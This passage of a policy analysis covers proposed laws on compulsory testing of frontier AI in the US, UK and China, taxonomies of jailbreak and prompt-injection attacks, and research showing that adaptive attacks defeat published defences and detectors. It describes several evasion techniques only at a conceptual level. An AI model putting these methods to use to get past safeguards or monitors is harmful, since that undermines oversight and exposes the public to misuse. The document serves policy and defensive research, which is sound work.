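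The delay was short, at twelve days, and OpenAI's compliance does not prove that it had no choice. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest. OpenAI described its decision as the best route to wider access. According to Stratfor, a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

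### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the most direct form of compulsion in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Developers that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*.

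The programme would evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Red-teaming suits only some of the incidents covered. A tester can try to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but it is hard to think of a prompt that would show whether the model will cause accountants to lose their jobs.

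The programme would last up to seven years unless Congress renewed it, and lawmakers would receive a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days. The bill is still with the Senate's commerce committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

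### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more elaborate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, private organisations licensed by the government would judge whether the biggest developers are safe enough.

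Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release, including the results of its risk assessments. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had followed the framework. These duties closely resemble those in California and Illinois, and here too a developer could pass the audit by running outdated attacks if that was what its framework promised.

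The stricter check applies to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) to assess whether the framework is good enough and whether the developer has followed it, so the IVO ought to object to such a promise. The IVO would have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its assessment would include models the company uses only internally.

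The bill's sections on audits and verification do not mention red-teaming. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary's approval, and a plan for making them "keep pace" with changes in how companies develop models. Whether models undergo adversarial testing would therefore depend on what organisations propose and what the Under Secretary accepts.

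This part of the bill deals with outdated tests more directly than Article 55 or the state laws do. The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence on finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete", so a tester that relies on old attacks risks losing its business. Other provisions weaken that incentive somewhat, because a licensed IVO could not be liable for catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct.

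Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in January and someone publishes a universal jailbreak in February. As in California, the jailbreak alone would not require the developer to file a report. But once the IVO concluded that its January finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a new report. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to judge it. These deadlines are short by legal standards, but the first would run only from the date the IVO reached its conclusion, so a slow or incurious IVO could leave the old finding in place for months.

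An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that definition, the same jailbreak might be tolerable in a model expected to lead to great medical advances but unacceptable in one used mostly to write advertisements. Neither the benefits nor the risk is easy to measure, so two competent organisations could disagree widely about the same model.

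The bill does not require an IVO to approve a model before release, so a developer could launch one in March and receive the next regular report in June. Violations would cost up to $1 million each per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

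The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment before hiring one, and the first report could come six months later. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

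### Other federal and state proposals

On September 18, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Mills reports that it would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would evaluate whether people could use a model for cyberattacks or to help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make the voluntary review in Trump's order compulsory and extend it beyond hacking. The duty Mills describes is to grant access, and it is unclear what would happen if the NSA found a problem.

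Senators were also negotiating a broader bill that month. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

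Some other proposals have less to do with testing. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 bill would require outside audits. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would give CAISI a basis in statute, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI now exists at the administration's discretion.

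| Federal proposal | Who tests | When | Against what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Before release | Risk of "adverse AI incidents" | No release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisation, for very large developers | At least every six months | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation; emergency orders |
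| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release | Use in cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Unclear beyond the duty to give access |
| Senate draft | Developer supplies proof | When the commerce secretary asks | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Government could block a model |

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to advance independent oversight of AI. A California proposal from December, which is not law, would place safety auditors inside AI developers. Auditors working on site could spot a weak test in time to improve it, and could follow models that are never released to the public. But the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits and independent verification of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it in that form, California probably could not adopt the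 proposal, and the duties already in force in California and due to begin in New York and Illinois would also be at risk.

### The British position

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, including Fable 5, but no statute entitles it to access them. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this lack of statutory powers as a gap, alongside the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

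The government does not intend to fill that gap with a law. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on December 6 that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his answer as a rejection of compulsory independent testing. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quoted his reasoning that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China, and that it "would be counterproductive" for Britain to lose access to them.

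Reynolds's argument is stronger against a law that slows AI down than against one that requires tests. The largest American developers already let the institute test some of their models. Making that compulsory would add little to their burden unless the law also brought long delays, publication of the results or large fines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also accepted stricter duties elsewhere by signing the EU's Code of Practice, though a company might accept rules for the much bigger EU market that it would not accept for Britain alone.

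Keeping testing voluntary does not guarantee Britain access to models either. When the US government imposed export controls in June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for users everywhere, including Britain. A government that relies on foreign companies' voluntary cooperation therefore also depends on those companies' governments.

### What compulsion would change

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for compulsory, independent evaluations. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). A company can refuse a voluntary test, cut it short or keep the results to itself.

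So far, developers have cooperated more often than they have refused. Five leading developers have signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testers, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. The case for compulsory testing therefore rests mainly on companies that have not signed and on what the others might do under more commercial pressure. That case would be weak if the current arrangement were purely cooperative and seemed likely to last. But if companies cooperate because they fear export controls, they already face a kind of compulsion, without published rules or a settled procedure for appeal.

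Reviews can be too short. Trump's June order cut the review period from 90 days in the draft to 30, and a rushed team finds fewer weaknesses. Opponents answer that longer reviews hurt the people who would use the model for defence. For example, Anthropic first shared Mythos with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software, and the White House then opposed a plan to add 70 more. Under the order, the government gets a model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, so any delay affects defenders first.

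The harm from that delay depends on whether attackers have access to a comparable model. If nobody else has one, attackers have to wait too, and defenders lose fairly little. A month's delay does more harm if a foreign rival is only weeks behind. Stratfor makes the related commercial argument that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Testing and defence can also happen at the same time. In late June, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained restricted, and a compulsory review could work the same way. However, making review compulsory does not by itself make tests longer, and the FRONTIER Act sets no minimum period of testing before release.

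Making testing compulsory does not by itself make the results public. A compulsory NSA review could be just as secret as the voluntary one, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted versions of the IVOs' reports. For people who object mainly to secrecy, the publication clause matters more than whether testing is compulsory.

Political misuse is the objection that both left and right take most seriously. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and extend to control over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the other's. The center still wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models,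 with disclosure and judicial review.

These are good reasons to distrust an unlimited power to approve models, but the present arrangement offers little protection against the same abuses. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give written grounds for a final emergency order, defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and send every order to Congress. Courts could review the final order. Political appointees could still put pressure on the testers, because they would license them and could revoke their licences. The reports about CAISI's staff and the White House make that a realistic concern.

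A shortage of skilled testers may be the hardest objection to answer by drafting a better bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods "that do not yet exist". A mandate could create steady demand for testers and so help to train them, but in its first years it might also produce confident reports from people who do not know the current attacks. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage. Their bill requires a yearly study of whether there are enough IVOs. The duty to hire one begins only after the government has licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work, so it would never begin if no qualified organisation applied.

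## Whether a standard can be built on attack families

Testers who do not know the current attacks could do better work if a standard specified what to try. A list of exact prompts would be of little use, because a developer could block those prompts without fixing anything else. Standards bodies could instead list attack families and require testers to try several attacks from each. That list would go out of date more slowly, but the test would be informative only if results on a few attacks in a family predict results on the rest.

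### Prompts, techniques and weaknesses

The term "attack family" can refer to groups of very different breadth. In the bookshop example, the exact wording of the crossword request is a single prompt. Hiding a forbidden question in a game is a technique, which also covers the quiz and the charades. All three games exploit a weakness in the chatbot, which learned to decline plain questions about endings but not disguised ones. A question in Latin might exploit it without any game.

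A standard that listed specific prompts would be easy to apply but also easy to cheat. One that listed weaknesses might stay valid for years, but two testers asked to check whether a chatbot recognises disguised questions could run very different tests and reach opposite results. Listing techniques is a reasonable compromise, and most published attack families are defined at roughly that level of detail.

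*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes two weaknesses behind many handwritten jailbreaks. One is "mismatched generalization", where a request is unlike the examples used in safety training but the model can still understand it. The bookshop's disguised questions work this way. The other is "competing objectives", where an attacker exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to take on a role. The taxonomy traces prompt injection instead to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text on a web page can act as a command.

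### How the main taxonomies draw the lines

NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. It then considers what the attacker must control, such as the prompt or a document that the model will read. Prompt injection appears under all four goals because it can serve each one. A law requiring developers to "test for prompt injection" would therefore not specify whether they should look for leaked data, dangerous answers or both.

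The NIST taxonomy separates jailbreaks found by a search algorithm from those written by people and those generated by another AI model. These families mostly describe how an attack is found, not why it works. A person and an AI model could write the same role-play prompt, which would then belong to two families.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called *ATLAS* (2026). It groups techniques and sub-techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access to a model. In May MITRE (2026) reported that it had expanded the catalogue's coverage of threats and begun writing software to imitate attacks, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. ATLAS covers steps that involve no jailbreak, such as stealing passwords from the configuration of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks.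 That makes it a better basis than a list of jailbreaks for testing the software around a model.

The software security foundation OWASP instead lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It published the third version on August 4, 2026, with prompt injection again in first place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" come next, SC Media reported. Prompt injection is an attack, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault in which an AI system has more power than it needs. One incident could involve all three if hidden instructions led an assistant with too much power to send out customers' records. Misinformation, also on the list, can occur without an attacker. OWASP's categories help in deciding what to protect, but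 not all of them are attack families.

Researchers do not agree on the families either. *SoK* (2025), a review of the filters that guard language models, uses five categories of jailbreak. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, uses twelve. Both include a method called DrAttack, which *SoK* classes as an "implicit" attack and *Beyond AUROC* describes as splitting up a request. Three of the twelve families are versions of one persuasion method that differ only in which AI model generates the prompts. By the paper's descriptions, the twelve families fall into about eight groups.

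The way a standard counts families can change a model's score. Suppose a model blocks everything except persuasion, which succeeds half the time. Its average attack success rate is 12.5% over the twelve families but 6.25% over the eight groups. A standard that capped the average at 10% without fixing the families would let the developer pass by averaging over the eight groups.

Even an agreed attack family can produce a misleading test if its examples are too alike. In one of the twelve families, every prompt contained essentially the same harmful request and differed mainly in the characters added at the end. A detector could do well just by recognising the request. The researchers therefore built 850 prompts with 850 different requests, and also tested the same requests without the added characters. Any test standard would need a similar check that it measures resistance to the technique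 rather than familiarity with the subject.

None of these taxonomies is a ready-made legal test. NIST's is voluntary guidance meant to inform later standards, and Vassilev and colleagues describe its terms as a starting point, not a complete list.

### China's question banks

China has the most specific official test. Its 2023 rules require providers of public chatbots that could shape public opinion to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, gives the details. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. According to CSET's translation, that document already called for a bank of content questions and a bank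 of questions the model should refuse.

The 2025 standard lists 31 types of risk in model output, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets, and unreliable answers in services such as medical information. Assessors draw their questions from three banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
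| Content questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the content questions, people check one sample of at least 1,000 answers and software checks another. Both samples must reach 90%. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever builds the bank can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

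These are clear pass marks, which European and American laws lack, but they are loose for dangerous capabilities. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and each counts equally. The list of 31 types doesn't specifically include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test is better suited to controlling what chatbots tell the public than to preventing a single catastrophic answer.

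The standard requires testers to ask harmful questions, which it sorts by subject, but it does not require them to disguise the questions or use other adversarial attacks. A provider could include jailbreaks, since the standard describes one kind of question bank as containing questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". But a service could also pass without being tested against any jailbreak.

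A separate duty requires providers to monitor user input to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. The assessor verifies this by reading documents, which must cover a monitoring system, a plan for detecting malicious input, and logs or other records. A provider whose detector works poorly could therefore pass if its documents are in order.

Developers can also train for the test. As an example of good practice, the standard describes using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. It does not require providers to keep those questions out of the bank used for the formal assessment. If the two banks overlap, a refusal rate of 95% might show only that the model has learned those questions.

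Sorting by subject still has an advantage, because harmful subjects change more slowly than jailbreaks do. NIST's taxonomy notes that the same techniques often work across different kinds of misuse. A test could therefore apply each technique to each subject. China's 31 risks and the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* would make 372 combinations. At twenty prompts each, the test would need 7,440 prompts, which is a lot for a team of people but modest for software.

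### The international standard on red-teaming

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on red-teaming, numbered 42119-7. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, it will offer "technology-agnostic guidance", which is not tied to one kind of AI. It will cover terminology, how to identify risks and attack vectors, and how to plan and run an assessment, in line with existing software testing standards. The German standards body DIN still lists it on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as an approved work item under a joint group from two ISO/IEC committees.

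A companion project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, deals more directly with language models. It covers assessing the quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text, and includes red-teaming as a method. A working group has prepared a draft that builds on part 7.

Neither scope calls for a list of attacks that every tester must run. Guidance on method would probably make red-team reports easier to compare, because testers would define their terms and record their work similarly. It would also stay useful as attacks change, since the steps in planning an assessment change less than the attacks do. But a developer could follow a sound procedure and still choose outdated jailbreaks, unless the final text limits which attacks it can choose.

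### How well a few examples cover a family

The argument for families is that most new attacks are variations on old ones, so a defence based on a few can stop the rest. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. They noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They therefore measured how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a single example, rather than looking for a perfect defence.

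The researchers tested six attack strategies on three language models, each with a filter that screened incoming prompts. They gave the defence one successful attack from each strategy. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on innocent messages. They then tested it against new attacks of the same form and altered versions that it had not seen. For example, after training the filter on requests written in certain codes, they tested it on requests in a different code.

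The best method cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15, while refusing only slightly more innocent requests. The models tested are now old, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration that a defence can generalise beyond an attack's exact wording.

Suppose an attack works half the time before the developer trains a filter against it. A 240-fold reduction cuts the success rate of the published form to about 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction cuts that of a variation to about 3.3%. If the law allowed a success rate of up to 1%, the developer would pass a test that used the published form and fail one that used the variation. The evidence for training on families is therefore also a reason not to test only on published examples.

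Testing only on familiar attacks can also make two unequal defences look alike, so a tester might pass both. In Peng and colleagues' study, one method had an AI model write text patterns that blocked matching prompts. Given one example of each attack strategy, both this method and the retrained filter reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. On altered versions of those attacks, the text patterns did much worse than the filter.

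The best method depended heavily on the imitations. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, versus 1.3% with the full set. So "the developer trained against this family" could describe very unequal efforts, depending on how many variations the training included.

The altered attacks all came from strategies that the filter had already seen. *Rapid Response* therefore provides good evidence about variations within a family but none about new families. It also warns that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks to evade it.

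### Whether protection carries over to new families

Researchers can test protection against a new family of attacks by leaving one family out of the training data and then attacking with it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this for attempts to extract a system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to a model. In each of four rounds, the researchers trained their detector on three families and tested it on the fourth. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms on the innocent prompts in the test.

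That is almost perfect transfer, but on an easy version of the problem. All four families had the same aim, so the detector may have learned to recognise that aim, whereas attackers can use jailbreaks to seek anything from a computer virus to a poison. The researchers also named the families after the tools or papers that produced the attacks, so the mechanisms may not have been very different.

Results on jailbreaks more generally are less encouraging. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites research in which the performance of filters varied drastically with the style of jailbreak. On unfamiliar data, simple methods sometimes matched or beat the leading detectors, probably because those detectors had learned peculiarities of the datasets used to build them.

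In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) also start from the problem that detectors get worse when new attack methods appear. They ask whether a monitor could at least detect that the attacks reaching a model came from a method new to the monitor.

Their monitor examines the model's internal representation of each prompt, the pattern of numbers that the prompt produces inside it. For each known attack method k, the monitor calculates a value pₖ, roughly the share of that method's stored examples that look at least as untypical of it as the new prompt does. A small pₖ means a poor match. The monitor averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts, which gives a high number if the match has been consistently poor, and then takes the lowest average across all known methods:

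C = minₖ [ (1/10) Σ −log pₖ ]

If C is high, even the best-matching known method fits the recent prompts poorly. The monitor raises an alarm when C stays above a set threshold for three prompts in a row. Because C is the minimum across known methods, prompts that fit one method do not trigger an alarm just because they do not fit another.

This monitor detected 45.8% of the unseen attack sources. An alternative that used the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing filter raised the share of originally successful attacks flagged in time to stop a harmful answer by 7 to 10 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but even the better monitor missed about a third of the unseen sources.

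Some of the missed sources may have resembled known ones so closely that a filter trained on the old attacks would stop them too. That would support the case for families, but the detection rates alone do not show how often it happened. The study does suggest a practical definition, which is that a family is new if no known method explains it. However, Qian and colleagues define a source as an attack method applied to a particular model, so the same prompts might count as new for one model and familiar for another. A single industry-wide list of families could not reflect that difference.

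A test based on families can therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about close relatives of the attacks it includes, as long as some of the included attacks are new to the developer. It provides much less evidence about unrelated attacks, and a regulator who used a pass on twelve families to predict the result on a thirteenth would usually be guessing.

### Attacks that depend on new abilities

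Some attacks become possible only when models gain a new ability. One of the six strategies in *Rapid Response* uses a very long prompt filled with examples to weaken a model's tendency to refuse. A model that could read only a few pages at a time would have been largely safe from this attack, so nobody listing attacks on such models would have had reason to include it.

Images and tools have had a similar effect. The security company Invicti, discussing the 2026 OWASP list, describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a growing and mostly undefended route for prompt injection. If an AI system has a lasting memory, an injected instruction can also affect later conversations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that the catalogue entry "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and that new entries covered the theft of data through an agent's tools. A statute that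 cited the old entry by name would now refer to something the catalogue no longer lists.

A standard that named weaknesses would have worked better here. Instructions hidden in an image and instructions on a web page exploit the same weakness, which is that the model has no separate channel for commands. Regulators could therefore require a test of each new kind of input or tool a model gains, to see whether it can carry instructions from an attacker. This requirement would apply even if nobody had discovered the attack yet, but it would still miss weaknesses that nobody has identified.

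Existing families can also remain useful for unforeseen systems. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to entries in ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If several attacks depend on the same technique, a defence against it could stop them all, even if they otherwise differ. This is perhaps the best argument for a detailed catalogue, though it supports using families to plan defences more than using them to certify a model.

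### Combinations of families

An attacker can use two or more techniques at once. Twelve families give 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three. Software could test all 66 pairs, but a catalogue of 100 techniques would have 4,950 pairs, most of them pointless or impossible, so testers would have to choose which ones to test.

A model that resists two techniques separately may not resist them together. Suppose the bookshop adds two filters, one that detects when a customer is narrowing down the suspects one question at a time, and another that detects any single question about an ending, even in a foreign language. A customer who narrows down the suspects in Latin may get past both, because the first filter works only in English and no single question is openly about the ending.

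*Rapid Response* included several combinations among its altered attacks. For instance, one strategy leads a model towards a forbidden subject over a long conversation, and the altered version also encodes the user's messages. The 15-fold reduction is therefore mildly reassuring about combinations. But it is an average that also covers simpler changes, such as making a long prompt longer, so it doesn't show how large the reduction was for combinations alone.

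If a standard classifies a combination of two attacks under either one, a developer that has tested each attack separately can claim to have covered the combination. A better rule would treat combinations as separate cases and require testers to try a sample of the more plausible ones.

### Families too broad to pass

Broad families create the opposite problem, because a developer can meet a requirement to test for them with very little testing. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that prompt injection can happen "everywhere a model reads untrusted input, which is to say everywhere". A developer could try one set of hidden instructions in one kind of document and truthfully report that it had tested for prompt injection.

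The results VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 show that such a statement would mean little. Prompt injection never succeeded in a restricted coding environment but often succeeded in a graphical interface, even though the model and the attack family were the same.

Dropping a family because it causes few recorded incidents would also be a mistake. Prompt injection stayed at the top of the OWASP list despite relatively few recorded incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP calls this a "defense effect", which suggests that the count is low partly because people are defending against the attack. If a standards body removed the family, developers might relax the defences that were keeping the number down.

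Standards bodies can make a family narrow enough to test by specifying the technique, the settings in which testers must try it and the minimum number of distinct variations. They can also require a separate result for each family, so that a good average does not hide a serious failure. The tests should include some variations the developer has never seen, because *Rapid Response* found a large difference between familiar and altered attacks. Those variations lose much of their value once developers can train on them, so someone would have to keep writing new ones even if the list of families stayed the same.

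## Adaptive attackers and what a passed test shows

Fresh variations make a test harder to train for, but testers who write them in advance cannot tailor them to a defence they have not seen. Real attackers start after the developer has finished, so they can tailor their attacks to the defence. If the bookshop's owner installs a filter that blocks all 200 tricks on the testers' list, the chatbot will keep its perfect score until the list changes. That score does not show how long a customer would need to find another trick that works.

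Some researchers have designed attacks to break defences that had excellent published scores. Others have recorded how much time or money a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards of frontier models.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

The first large body of evidence comes from images altered to fool classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and circumvented seven. It concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

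Researchers took the criticism seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, and found that most of them added no robustness.

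The developers of nearly all 13 defences had tested them with adaptive attacks, and could truthfully have told a regulator so. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues did better by using familiar techniques more carefully. The original tests were inadequate, but they would probably have satisfied a law that required "adaptive testing" without further detail.

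The better tests would also be hard to write into a standard. No single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks always have to be tuned to the defence and cannot be automated. Researchers have since automated some adaptive attacks, with mixed success.

A checklist can fail in a similar way. Some defences for image classifiers look strong only because they hide the information that common attack software relies on. Researchers had identified five warning signs of this problem, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes how others began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. But the signs came from known cases and did not cover every case. A technical standard based on past failures could easily be misused in the same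 way.

These results apply only partly to frontier models. The attackers in the 2020 study had complete access to each classifier, including its internal workings, whereas a customer of a hosted chatbot sees only its answers. Making a classifier mislabel a picture is also a much smaller achievement than getting a chatbot to give detailed, usable help with a weapon.

### Twelve defences for language models

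In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a similar study of language models, *The Attacker Moves Second*. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

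The researchers tested some defences against both static and adaptive attacks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a static benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen a model's input, three, including a commercial product from Google, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

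Nasr and colleagues used both software and people as attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of participants broke it. Even so, a test using software alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses people found.

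The automated search succeeded somewhat more often when the researchers gave it details of the defence. Against one defence that depends on a hidden check, its success rate was 76% without any information about the check and 95% with full details. A developer that keeps its design secret from testers will therefore get a somewhat better score than it deserves, but will gain only modest protection from real attackers.

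The study shows that these defences can be broken, but not how difficult a criminal would find it. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and say they were not trying to measure difficulty. For each defence, they also chose the attack they thought most likely to work, so the 12 figures cannot be used to rank the defences. Most of the defences came from research papers and protected a model largely on their own, whereas a frontier developer combines several safeguards, watches for suspicious accounts and repairs weaknesses after release.

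Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attackers, but they object to the conclusions people draw from weak tests. They think no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that good testers can at most try very hard to break it and fail. A regulator who reads "no successful attacks" in a report would therefore need to know how hard the testers tried.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

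Two breakable defences can differ greatly in how long they take to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures this difference in hours of expert work. The institute's red-teamers tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that would work on requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

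The experts broke the first system using a weakness that was already public, but they had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. A static test of published jailbreaks could therefore have exposed the first system's weakness. The second system would probably have passed that test, even though an expert could break it in about a working day. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

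The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which is a generous reading of two data points. The institute does not name the systems or say that one replaced the other, so some of the difference may be between developers rather than generations. With only one attempt on each system, luck could also explain part of it.

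The institute describes progress as uneven. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely available attacks. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had improved much less, because users can remove the refusals and turn off any filters.

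More capable models do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. A 40-fold gain in one company's biology safeguards is therefore no reason to expect a similar gain at another company, or in the same company's safeguards against hacking.

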